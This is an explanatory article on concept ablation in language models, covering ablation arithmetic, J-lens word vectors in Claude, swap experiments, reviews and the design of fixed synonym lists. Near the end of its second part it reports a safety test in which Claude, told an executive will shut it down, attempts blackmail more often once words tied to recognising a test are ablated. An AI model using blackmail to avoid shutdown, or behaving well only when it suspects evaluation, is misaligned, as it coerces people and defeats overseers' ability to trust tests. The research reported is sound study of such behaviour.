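# Lexical and semantic scope of concept ablation in language models

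## How a concept is removed, and what the removal might reach

Concept ablation is an experimental technique for studying how language models work internally. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce the next word. Researchers identify the part of the activations that seems to represent a concept, delete it while the model runs, and compare the output with and without the deletion. A model that stops writing "dog" after such an edit may still have the concept of a dog. It might still write "canine", or "perro" in a Spanish sentence, or give the right number of legs for the animal that barks. That depends on whether the edit removed the word, the idea behind it, or some mixture of the two.

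### Tokens, the residual stream and the unembedding

Language models work on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "dog" is often one token. Rarer words are split into several tokens, sometimes in ways unrelated to their meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* gives the example of "northeastern", which might split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which is "north" or "east". Spelling variants also add entries, so "Dog" is usually a different token from "dog".

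At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, this vector holds little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, but by the last layer it holds the prediction of the next token.

The unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token, turns that last vector into scores. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the vector, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The score is high when the two point in the same direction. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of all the results.

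If a word corresponds to a row, and so to a direction, a concept may correspond to a direction too. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In its classic illustration, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that gender is a direction that can be added or subtracted. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in several models. These don't refute the weak version, but the weak version doesn't establish that any particular concept is a direction, so each experiment that relies on a "dog direction" has to justify that assumption.

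There are several ways to get such a direction. One common method takes the average activation over prompts that show the concept and subtracts the average over prompts that do not. Another uses word pairs like king and queen. A third assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary, as with the J-lens vectors that researchers have used on Claude. These methods may produce different directions for the same concept. A direction built from one token's effect on the output is biased towards that token, while an average over many prompts about dogs may pick up barking, pets and leashes along with the animal.

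### The ablation formula

Write h for the residual vector and u for the concept direction, scaled to length one. The dot product h·u measures how much of h lies along u, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Since u·u = 1, the new vector satisfies h′·u = h·u − h·u = 0. It has no component along u, and its component at right angles to u is unchanged.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) is an ordinary use of the formula, except that the direction represents a type of behaviour, derailed answers, rather than a word. The paper applied the subtraction at every layer so that no later layer would receive a signal along u. Derailed answers fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. As a control, removing a random direction of the same length barely changed the counts (19 and 23), which rules out that any deletion would have had the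 same effect. But this control is fairly easy to pass, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to nearly everything, so removing it takes out very little. Removing the direction of an unrelated but active concept would be a harder test.

Now take a second word, with its own unit direction w. Before the ablation its score is h·w. Afterwards it is

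h′·w = h·w − (h·u)(u·w)

so the score falls by the product of two numbers. The first, h·u, says how strongly the removed concept was present. The second, u·w, is the overlap between the two directions: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they stand at right angles. With zero overlap the second word loses nothing, however much the two words have in common for a human reader. With negative overlap its score goes up.

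If all concept directions were at right angles to each other, removing one would leave the rest unchanged. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this among the convenient properties people hope linear representations have, and notes that it rarely holds perfectly. The imperfection is welcome for the question about "canine" and "perro", because removing a direction can affect other words only if their directions overlap with it.

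### A worked example

In a toy model with a vocabulary of three words, "dog" has a score of 4, and "canine" and "perro" each have a score of 3. The overlap of "dog" with "canine" is 0.5, and with "perro" 0.2. If a researcher removes the "dog" direction, the score for "canine" falls by 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the score for "perro" falls by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

| Word | Overlap with "dog" | Score before | Score after removing "dog" | Probability before | Probability after |
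|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 4 | 0 | 58% | 8% |
| canine | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 21% | 21% |
| perro | 0.2 | 3 | 2.2 | 21% | 71% |

The Spanish translation is now the most likely output. Someone who checked only for the word "dog" would report that the removal had worked, even though the model would still name the animal in Spanish most of the time.

The score for "canine" dropped by two thirds, but its probability did not change, because a word's probability depends on its score relative to its competitors' scores, and the main competitor's score had also fallen sharply. A researcher who measured only probabilities would wrongly conclude that the ablation had not affected the synonym. For the score of "canine" to fall to zero along with that of "dog", the overlap would have had to be 0.75.

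The researcher could instead remove all three directions together by subtracting the part of h that lies in their span, which is the set of all vectors that combinations of the three can produce. If the directions are the columns of a matrix V with pseudoinverse V⁺, the formula becomes h′ = h − VV⁺h. The result is at right angles to all three directions, so all three scores are zero. Removing the directions one at a time does not quite work, because after the "dog" score reaches zero, subtracting the "canine" direction lowers it by 1 × 0.5, to −0.5.

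Even then, the model can produce a word whose score is zero. In this three-word vocabulary, equal scores give each word a one-in-three chance. In a real model, many other tokens would have positive scores and so be more likely. Removing more directions also affects "wolf", "puppy" and "lobo", which lose whatever overlap they had with any part of the span. If the researcher had removed thirty directions, the model might fail to mention dogs only because it had become worse at all related concepts.

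### Where the arithmetic holds

The toy model is linear because its scores are dot products and nothing happens between the deletion and the output. In a real model, this is almost exactly true only after the last layer. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) shows that removing u there shifts each token's score by a fixed number for that token, multiplied by a factor that depends on how closely the current vector lines up with u. The paper calls the list of these fixed numbers the footprint of u. In the toy model, the footprint is the overlap column of the table. The one difference is that real models rescale the vector to a standard size before the unembedding. This multiplies all the scores by a common positive factor, which changes the probabilities somewhat but not the ranking. Across eight models, the paper's formula correctly predicted the first token after an ablation on 96.1% of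 prompts.

However, an edit at that point can only affect which token comes out, because all the layers that might have used the concept to work something out have already run. To interfere with reasoning, a researcher has to ablate earlier, where the overlap calculation is at best a first approximation because every remaining layer can alter the edit's effect. The theory behind concept directions has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues point out that the main mathematical results supporting linear representations cover only the final layer, although researchers often cite them to justify work on the middle layers.

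Later layers can rebuild a removed concept from the earlier text, which is still available to them. If that text describes a barking pet, they can derive "dog" again. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports an example in Ouro, one of the models it covers, which passes its activations through the same layers in several loops. Deleting a single concept direction in the second loop alone left 42 of 42 correct answers in place, because the later loops derived the content again. Deleting a ten-direction subspace in the same loop left 6 of 42. The experiment counted correct answers and did not separately check synonyms or translations, so it shows that the number of directions deleted matters, but not which alternative forms the extra directions carried.

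Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) defines as later components making up for the ablation of earlier ones. Self-repair can also happen without any component switching on to rebuild what was lost. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found components that counteract a signal even in the unablated model. When the signal is removed, this opposing effect weakens, so part of the behaviour survives.

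The estimated direction may also be slightly wrong. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, argues that an estimated direction only approximates the one the model uses, so ablating it removes only part of the concept. Strengthening the ablation to compensate amplifies the error along with the signal. A synonym may therefore survive for at least three reasons: low overlap, reconstruction, or a poor estimate of u.

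### How much do real words overlap?

The overlaps of 0.5 and 0.2 in the toy example are invented, and real overlaps vary by model. In *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023) compared the input embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the network, of two families of multilingual models. In mT5, a token's 50 nearest neighbours came from 7.61 writing systems on average and were often translations of it. In XLM-RoBERTa, the embeddings grouped by writing system instead, and a linear boundary could separate the systems with 99.2% accuracy. Embeddings are more consistent within one family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that tokens keep similar orientations relative to each other across models of different sizes that share a tokenizer. A result about "perro" in one model may therefore hold for others in its family but fail in a different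 family.

In the Anthropic review, the author guesses that such overlaps arise because translations of a word are substantially similar and differ mostly by a vector for the language. If so, "dog" and "perro" would share a meaning part and differ in a language part. Removing only the shared part would suppress both words. Removing the whole "dog" direction would also remove some of the English part, and would suppress "perro" less.

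Word forms appear to matter more inside the network than this picture suggests. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared the neurons that respond to the same word in two meanings (the "bank" that lends money and the "bank" of a river) with the neurons that respond to two synonyms. The shared word form produced more overlap than the shared meaning in all nine models they tested. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. In GPT-2, the gap narrowed with depth but did not close. These similarities between neuron activations can't be used directly in the ablation formula, but they suggest that an edit aimed at a meaning could easily affect a spelling instead, missing the synonym and damaging an unrelated sense of the same word.

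The cosine between the unembedding rows for "dog" and "canine" is not a safe guide to how far an ablation will spread. Nielsen (2026) proves in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* that this cosine gives no information about the model's probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row changes every score by the same amount, which softmax ignores, yet it can move the cosine between two chosen rows from 0.95 to −1. Two models with identical outputs could therefore have quite different "dog" rows, and ablating along those rows could have different effects in each. For a fixed direction u, the new ranking depends on the difference between two words' overlaps with u, which a common shift does not change. The dependable way to learn what an ablation reaches is to run it and check its effect on other words.

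### Lexical and semantic scope

An ablation has lexical scope if it affects only a particular word form, and semantic scope if it affects the concept however the model expresses it. Alternative forms are other ways of expressing the concept. For "dog", they include synonyms such as "canine", inflections such as "dogs" and translations such as "perro". In the worked example, removing "dog" alone had mostly lexical scope, with some effect on the synonym. Removing the span reduced the scores of all three forms to zero, but this shows semantic scope only over the forms in the example's vocabulary, which did not include "hound" or the German "Hund". This is why some researchers test against a frozen list, a set of alternative forms fixed before anyone sees the results.

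Both terms describe what happens to expression. A model can also use a concept without expressing it in the output, so an ablation has three possible effects to measure separately. The model may lose the ability to say the word. It may lose the ability to express the concept in any form, which a researcher can check by asking for a synonym or by asking in Spanish. And it may lose the ability to use the concept to answer a question. "How many legs does the animal that barks have?" tests this last ability well because the answer, "four", contains no word for a dog, so blocking only dog words cannot prevent the model from giving it.

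In practice, an edit can change some uses of a concept and leave others intact. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude read short passages in a language that the text never named. The researchers then made a swap, an edit that removes one concept's component and puts another's in its place, exchanging Spanish for French. When asked to name the language of a Spanish passage, the model now answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, so the edit had reached the use of the concept as well as its name. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The paper reports the same pattern across eight passages. Writing Spanish requires the information that the text is Spanish just as much as naming an author does, so that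 information was evidently still present in a part of the activations that the swap had not changed.

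## Word-indexed directions in Claude, and an English edit that changes a Chinese answer

The directions that exchanged Spanish for French each correspond to a single token in Claude's vocabulary. Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Because each direction is tied to a word, a researcher can edit the direction for one word and see how the edit affects other words for the same thing. In one of the paper's experiments, editing the directions for English words changed the model's Chinese answer.

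### One vector for each token

The method starts with how a small change to the residual vector h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final-layer vectors at position t and every later position. If the change is small enough, the resulting shifts are proportional to it, and the Jacobian is the matrix of those proportions. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the j-th number of h.

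A Jacobian computed on one prompt reflects both what the model tends to do with a piece of information and what it happens to be doing with it in that text. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the general tendency, so they averaged over starting positions, later positions and a thousand text samples of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

This gives one square matrix J_ℓ per layer. The J-lens vectors are the rows of W_U J_ℓ, where W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary token. If u is the unembedding row for "dog", the J-lens vector for "dog" at layer ℓ is J_ℓᵀu. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), the averaged vector is still the direction that raises the token's score fastest across contexts, as long as the nudge is small.

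Sorting the J-lens vectors by their dot product with an activation gives a ranked list of the words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later. In the middle layers, this list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it contains "spider". An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the unembedding directly to middle-layer activations, but it becomes less reliable the further the layer is from the output.

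Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the effect of the averaging in the J-lens. Let f(h) be the average final-layer vector at the present and later positions, given the activation h. Near an activation h₀, f(h₀ + δ) ≈ f(h₀) + J(h₀)δ, where J(h₀) is the local slope. The J-lens replaces these local slopes with their average. The best single straight-line fit to f over all the data has the slope Cov(f(h), h)Cov(h)⁻¹, which equals the average slope exactly if the activations are Gaussian. Real activations are not exactly Gaussian and f is curved, and each of these facts introduces an error into the J-lens. In the open model Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink towards the output, which may explain why J-lens readouts in roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise. Relying on a slope also matters for ablation, because a slope describes the effect of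 small changes, and deleting a whole component can be a large change.

Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs also supplies most of the average. In some of these pairs, a position affects the token right after it. Others involve a few positions that influence much of the later text or gather information from much of the earlier text. The first kind of effect looks like preparing to say a word, and the second more like keeping a concept available. Masking out either kind when building the lens made it better or worse at both together, so the J-lens vector for "dog" probably blends the word with the concept from the start.

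There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so any activation can be written as a combination of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that are combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and this component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a small, shared store of information supports speech and deliberate reasoning.

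Several of these vectors can represent a single idea. After Claude had read only the word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out that the 25 or so active vectors are often redundant and may describe different facets of one object or scene. Deleting one vector may therefore leave much of the idea in place.

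### What a swap does to other words

A swap takes a source token s and a target token t and puts their J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives two coordinates, c = V⁺h, which measure how much of each vector the activation contains. The operation σ exchanges the two coordinates, and the edited activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

If the coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap subtracts 2.5 times the "spider" vector and adds 2.5 times the "ant" vector. The part of h at right angles to both stays the same. Written out in full, the formula becomes

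h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

so the whole edit is one step along the difference between two vectors.

A swap therefore affects other words differently from an ablation. Ablating "spider" lowers another word's score in proportion to that word's overlap with "spider". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the score in proportion to the word's overlap with "ant" minus its overlap with "spider", so anything the two vectors have in common cancels.

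### The Chinese antonym

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude, in Chinese, for the antonym of 小 ("small"), and Claude answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens readout showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, as well as the word "Chinese". When the researchers swapped the English "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", Claude answered 长 ("long").

This edit used English vectors but changed an answer in Chinese, a language with a different script, which suggests that the vectors control more than English words. The researchers take this as a sign that Claude works out the antonym in a form close to English and then puts it into the language the prompt calls for.

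They also found components that could do the second step. A transcoder is a small network trained to imitate one of the model's layers using features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads one direction and writes another. One feature reads the concept of water in several languages, along with common French words such as "avec" and "dans", and writes "eau" and fragments that begin with "ea". Similar features write the beginnings of "amour" and "jeu". If Claude produces Chinese words in the same way, editing the concept before this step would change the word whatever the output language. However, these interpretations come from the features' weights, and the examples are French, so they only make the explanation plausible for Chinese.

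The experiment edited two English words at once, so it does not show that editing the vector for "big" alone would have been enough. It is a single example, with no test of "large" or of a third language. The swap both removed "big" and added "long". The new answer shows that adding "long" affected the Chinese output, but 长 could have replaced 大 simply by becoming more likely, even if removing "big" had no effect on 大.

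Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, guessed in a review commissioned by Anthropic that translations differ only by a language part. If so, a toy model shows how the English edit could change the Chinese answer. Let the vectors B and L stand for the meanings "big" and "long", and E and Z for English and Chinese. All four have length one and are at right angles to each other. The English word "big" is then B + E, 大 is B + Z, and 长 is L + Z. A model about to answer 大 has the activation B + Z.

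| Word | Score before | After removing English "big" | After swapping English "big" for English "long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English "big" (B + E) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| English "long" (L + E) | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 大 (B + Z) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 长 (L + Z) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Removing the English word takes away half of the meaning "big", but 大 still clearly ranks first. Swapping it turns B + Z into exactly L + Z, the vector for 长, because both English words contain the same English part, which cancels. The same English vector therefore has mostly lexical scope in an ablation but looks fully semantic in a swap. Claude's real vectors are surely messier, but the toy model shows that an ablation could have left the Chinese answer unchanged even though the swap changed it. For this prompt, Gurnee and colleagues report only the swap.

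The English words in the readout may partly reflect the texts used to build the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) built one J-lens from 100 English texts and another from 100 Chinese texts and applied both to the same activations. In a Qwen model, the two lenses ranked different tokens first on 51 to 80% of the 80 prompts, depending on the layer. On 39 of the 80, the top token was in Latin script with the English lens and in Chinese script with the Chinese lens. This split was less frequent with 300 texts and did not appear for digits or proper nouns. The finding weakens the claim that Claude "thinks in English", but the swap result still holds, since editing the English vectors did change the Chinese answer.

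### From naming a concept to using it

Several other experiments tested whether editing a word's vector changes answers that don't contain the word. In the largest, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts about different facts on the same subject, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They applied the same France-to-China swap to every prompt, and Claude answered with China's capital, language and continent.

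Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the new subject's answer Claude's top output in 76 of 192 trials. It succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals together, and none for numbers. In most failures Claude still gave the original answer, though the new one often ranked higher than before. Doubling the strength of the edit raised the total number of successes to 101.

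Swaps worked best when the original word's vector was strongly active before the edit, as it was for countries. The number vectors were only weakly active. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that differ from the vectors for "three" or "seven". The difference is important for ablation because the first explanation means that no word-like direction for the number matters to the task, while the second means that the concept has a direction but the researchers edited a different one.

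*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* repeated the 192 trials on Qwen and got 42%, close to the original 40%. The other two models it tested reached 38% and 13%.

These prompts contain the word "France", so the edit might just have rewritten the input. The two-hop prompts avoid this problem because the edited word does not appear in them. On the question about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The rate was 52% in the Qwen rerun, and 29% and 6% in the other two models.

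Claude seems to use the middle step of a two-hop question before it has the answer. Over the successful two-hop trials on Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the middle step (such as "spider" for "ant") took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer (such as "8" for "6"). If the "spider" vector simply contained some "8", so that the swap replaced one answer with another and no reasoning was involved, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. An arithmetic example also supports this. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude passes through 21 and then 42. Putting 63 in place of 42 made 70 far more likely, because only the addition of 7 remained. Putting 63 in place of 21 made 133 far more likely, because the doubling remained as well.

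These vectors also carry information other than meaning. When Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the vector for "fight" was active before the second line began, and that line ended with "the coming fight". Replacing the vector with the one for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light", including the word before the rhyme. A vector that represented only the idea of fighting would fit "battle" just as well, but "battle" doesn't rhyme with "night", so the "fight" vector must also carry something about the word's form.

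### When the researchers only removed

These results all come from swaps, so they don't show how much damage removal alone would do. In one comparison that did use removal, deleting the J-lens vector for the unspoken middle step changed Claude's output about twice as much as deleting the matching logit-lens vector. That comparison measured the total change in output probabilities, not which synonyms or translations became less likely.

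A broader ablation deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, across a band of layers. The researchers spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens, to avoid just blocking the answer. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero, but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge tests, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a text. Translation performance fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 without ablation. Reasoning and translation therefore depend on the J-space in general. But the ten vectors changed from position to position and usually covered more than one concept, so the result can't be attributed to the loss of any particular word.

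### Uses that the edit misses

In the Spanish passages, swapping Spanish for French changed some of Claude's answers but not others. Besides the famous author, the word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro changed from "Peseta" to "Franc". The swap did not affect the fluent continuation, and Claude still noticed the change of language when the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage. The word "Spanish" was about equally common in the J-lens readouts for all these tasks, so a concept's presence in the readout does not establish that the model is using that vector for the task.

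The researchers applied this swap only at the tokens of the question, so Claude could have continued the Spanish passage by looking back at the unaltered text. A second experiment rules this out by applying a swap at every position. Claude read text with lines of roughly constant width, and the swap mapped every count in the forties to one in the sixties. This changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65 when it was asked for the line width, and from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of that number. When asked just to continue the text, Claude broke the line in the same place as before. The pattern held over eleven passages.

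No number words appeared in the readout during the continuation, although Claude was evidently tracking the width. So even ablating "forty-six" in every language would probably leave this use of the number intact.

### How much of a concept the word vectors hold

Gurnee and colleagues also built concept vectors without using the J-lens. They recorded Claude's activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into a J-space component, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance.

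The researchers tested the two parts on a simple task in which Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They scaled all edits to the same size and counted a swap as a success if it brought the new item into Claude's top five outputs.

| Vectors used for the swap | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 88% |
| The J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
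| The remainders of the concept vectors | 5% |

Holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values reduced the remainder's 5% effect to zero. That effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

This is strong evidence about naming, but J-lens vectors have a built-in advantage on that task because the method selects them for their effect on output words. The two-hop questions are a fairer test. On those, the J-space component of an independently estimated vector succeeded in 61% of 90 trials, compared with 60% for the plain J-lens vectors. The rest of the vector succeeded in 28%, or 6% with the J-space coordinates held fixed. So for both naming and reasoning, most of the effect comes from a small part of the concept vector.

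The Spanish and line-width experiments are evidence that the remaining 93 or 94% of the variance is relevant to the concept, because they show that Claude can use information without routing it through the J-space. Whether adding a concept outside the J-space can influence the model without the concept's word appearing is a separate question. The effective part can combine sixteen word vectors, so it isn't limited to a single word form, but the experiment did not check which synonyms or translations were among them.

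### Why the layer matters

An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closest to testing scope, because it removed a single J-lens vector without replacing it. Claude read sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name the country described or, in the other condition, a different country. The researchers kept 63 items on which Claude did both reliably. They removed the vector for the implied concept either between 38% and 54% of the way through the network or between 75% and 92%.

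Removing the France vector late made Claude less likely to say "France", whether it was told to name the country or avoid naming it. Removing the vector early barely changed how often Claude named France when told to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told not to. Removing a different country's vector at the same strength increased these errors only slightly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude uses the early vector to hold back the word and the late one to say it.

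The same word vector can therefore have a different scope at each depth. Near the end of the network, the averaged Jacobian approaches the identity matrix, and the J-lens vector approaches the token's own unembedding row. Removing it there mostly lowers that token's score, so the edit is almost purely lexical. Removing it earlier can interfere with a use of the concept, but later layers can still recompute "France" from the croissants and the Louvre. Testing only naming would have shown no effect at the early layers and apparently complete success at the late ones, and both conclusions would have missed the effect on avoidance. The experiment shows that the uses affected by the ablation change with depth, but it tested no synonyms or translations at either depth, so it doesn't establish whether the effect on other word forms changes too.

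A failed edit may also reflect the choice of layer more than the concept. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for the antonym of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" gives "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens decodes both words as formatting tokens. From layer 21, the swap has no effect because later positions have already used the original word. For the pair "comfortable" and "unfold", the swap works at no layer, because the J-lens does not rank "comfortable" among its top five words until layer 23.

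### Words that take more than one token

The J-lens provides vectors only for single tokens, which Gurnee and colleagues list as a main limitation. "Blackmail" appears in the readout as the fragment "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". This makes alternative forms harder to test. If "dog" is one token but a synonym or translation takes several, the researcher can edit the vector for "dog" but has no vector for the other form, even though the model can still output it.

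Their partial solution is the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally follow but that didn't contain it. They averaged the activations at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for directions in which activations generally vary a lot. Swapping the resulting vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the names, did not change it.

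Across 112 word pairs, J-lens swaps became much less successful when the words had several tokens, but template swaps did not. However, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer in layers where the model is still computing an earlier step. Its vocabulary also has to be chosen in advance, and it still gives one vector per word, so it can provide a direction for a missing synonym but can't establish that the synonym shares a concept with the original.

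### Nanda's review and the Qwen replication

Nanda accepts the paper's central scientific claim, that models keep intermediate results in a form that other parts of the network can use. He is more cautious about individual results, including the multilingual one. Besides the likely overlap between translations, he suggests that English tokens may have longer unembedding rows because they are more common. Their scores would then vary more, and English words would reach the top of a readout more often for that reason alone. He still thinks the evidence favours English as Claude's default, and he does not consider the multilingual result crucial to the paper.

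Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens built from only 25 text samples. In the multilingual tests, they replicated both reading the English word and changing the answer by editing it. Swaps in the naming task had a weak positive effect. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of a mistake or because the model is weaker.

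The two-hop result was more troubling because swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, though both worked. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may share a general "Frenchness". An edit to "France" could then change "Paris" directly through this overlap, without a second reasoning step. He considers this unlikely for Claude because Claude's middle step could be changed earlier than its answer. In other models, a successful two-hop swap does not by itself show that the edit changed the reasoning.

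The team also found four Chinese tokens, meaning things like "what does it mean" and "this sentence", that tended to appear when Qwen read an ambiguous sentence. Pushing the activations strongly away from these tokens made Qwen miss puns, so it read "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a remark about nutrition. Ablation, which only removes the tokens' component from the activations, was "largely ineffective". The function may not depend on these directions alone, or the vectors may be too inaccurate to remove it. Ablating several related expressions together therefore does not necessarily remove what they have in common.

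Nanda's sharpest objection on this point concerns a safety test in which Claude learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which Claude said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that recognizing the test had helped keep Claude from attempting blackmail. Nanda thinks that banning those words from the output might have had a similar effect, because a model that can't write "this is a fake scenario" in its reasoning can't act on that sentence. He still expects that the ablation had some effect on the recognition itself, because before it Claude never attempted blackmail, even in the runs where it didn't mention a test.

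## Testing synonyms and translations with word lists fixed in advance

Nanda's objection to the blackmail experiment would be easier to settle if Gurnee and colleagues had also scored related words that they did not remove. If those words also became rarer, the edit probably affected the idea of a test, but if they replaced the removed words, it probably only suppressed specific words.

The direct test for a single concept would be to remove the direction for "dog" and score "canine", "hound", "perro" and "Hund" separately, using a word list fixed in advance. No published experiment appears to have done this. In *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed a single word's direction. They played recordings of barking to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, deleted the J-lens direction for "dog" just before the model answered, and scored "dog", "bark" and "animal",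 each in a different task. The scores for "dog" and "bark" fell more than when they removed the direction for "vehicle" or a random one, but the score for "animal" did not. None of these words is a synonym or translation of "dog".

In the closest test with word lists, Huang and Wang (2026, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*) edited progressively larger sets of word forms for the same concept in models that take both images and text.

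### Building the list

Fixing the word list before the ablation prevents researchers from fitting it to the result, which they can do without noticing because synonymy has no sharp boundary. For example, they might drop "hound" after it survives the ablation, reasoning that a hound is really a hunting dog, or add "puppy" as evidence of semantic scope after it disappears.

*Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) tested whether other words for visual patterns, such as "banded" and "lined" for "striped", would help a vision model find those patterns. The researchers fixed the words before testing. Average precision fell from 0.635 to 0.512, and it fell for nine of the ten patterns. The exception was "speckled", which gained slightly from "flecked" and "peppered". If the researchers had chosen their words after seeing the scores, they could have reported only that gain and made synonyms appear to help.

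The layers should also be fixed in advance, because the same edit can work at one depth and fail at another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) chose its layers independently of its own labels, from the range that Gurnee and colleagues had reported. It also compared word lists of several sizes with a control list, which is an easy way to check whether a result depends on list length.

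A synonym list has to suit the prompts of the experiment, so a thesaurus entry for the word alone isn't enough. In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) collected synonyms to train language models to predict meanings as well as words. They took candidates from two language models and the lexical database WordNet, then used another language model to keep those that could replace the original word without changing the sentence's meaning or grammatical form. For "safety" in a sentence about sun protection, this model kept only "protection", "prevention" and "care" out of 43 candidates. It rejected "security", which it had accepted in 22 of 25 sentences containing "safety".

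Zheng and Shani also compute an acceptance rate. If the judge keeps a synonym in k of the n sentences where it is a candidate, the rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The added constants prevent a synonym that was tested once and happened to be accepted from getting a rate of 1. "Protection" gets 26/27, or 0.96, and "care" gets 3/27, or 0.11. A researcher could fix a cut-off on this rate before the ablation. The researcher would take translations from a bilingual dictionary and label each word on the list as an inflection, synonym or translation, so that the groups can be scored separately.

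The entries should be single tokens because each token has exactly one score at each step. For a word made of two tokens, the probability is

p(word) = p(first token) × p(second token | first token)

so measuring it means running the model again with the first piece already in place. The first piece may also begin many other words. Even spacing matters: in the tokenizer of Qwen3-VL, "bicycle" is one token with a space in front of it and two tokens, "b" and "icycle", without one.

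### Scoring the list

The scores should come from the model's final output. A readout at the edited layer would confirm only that the subtraction worked.

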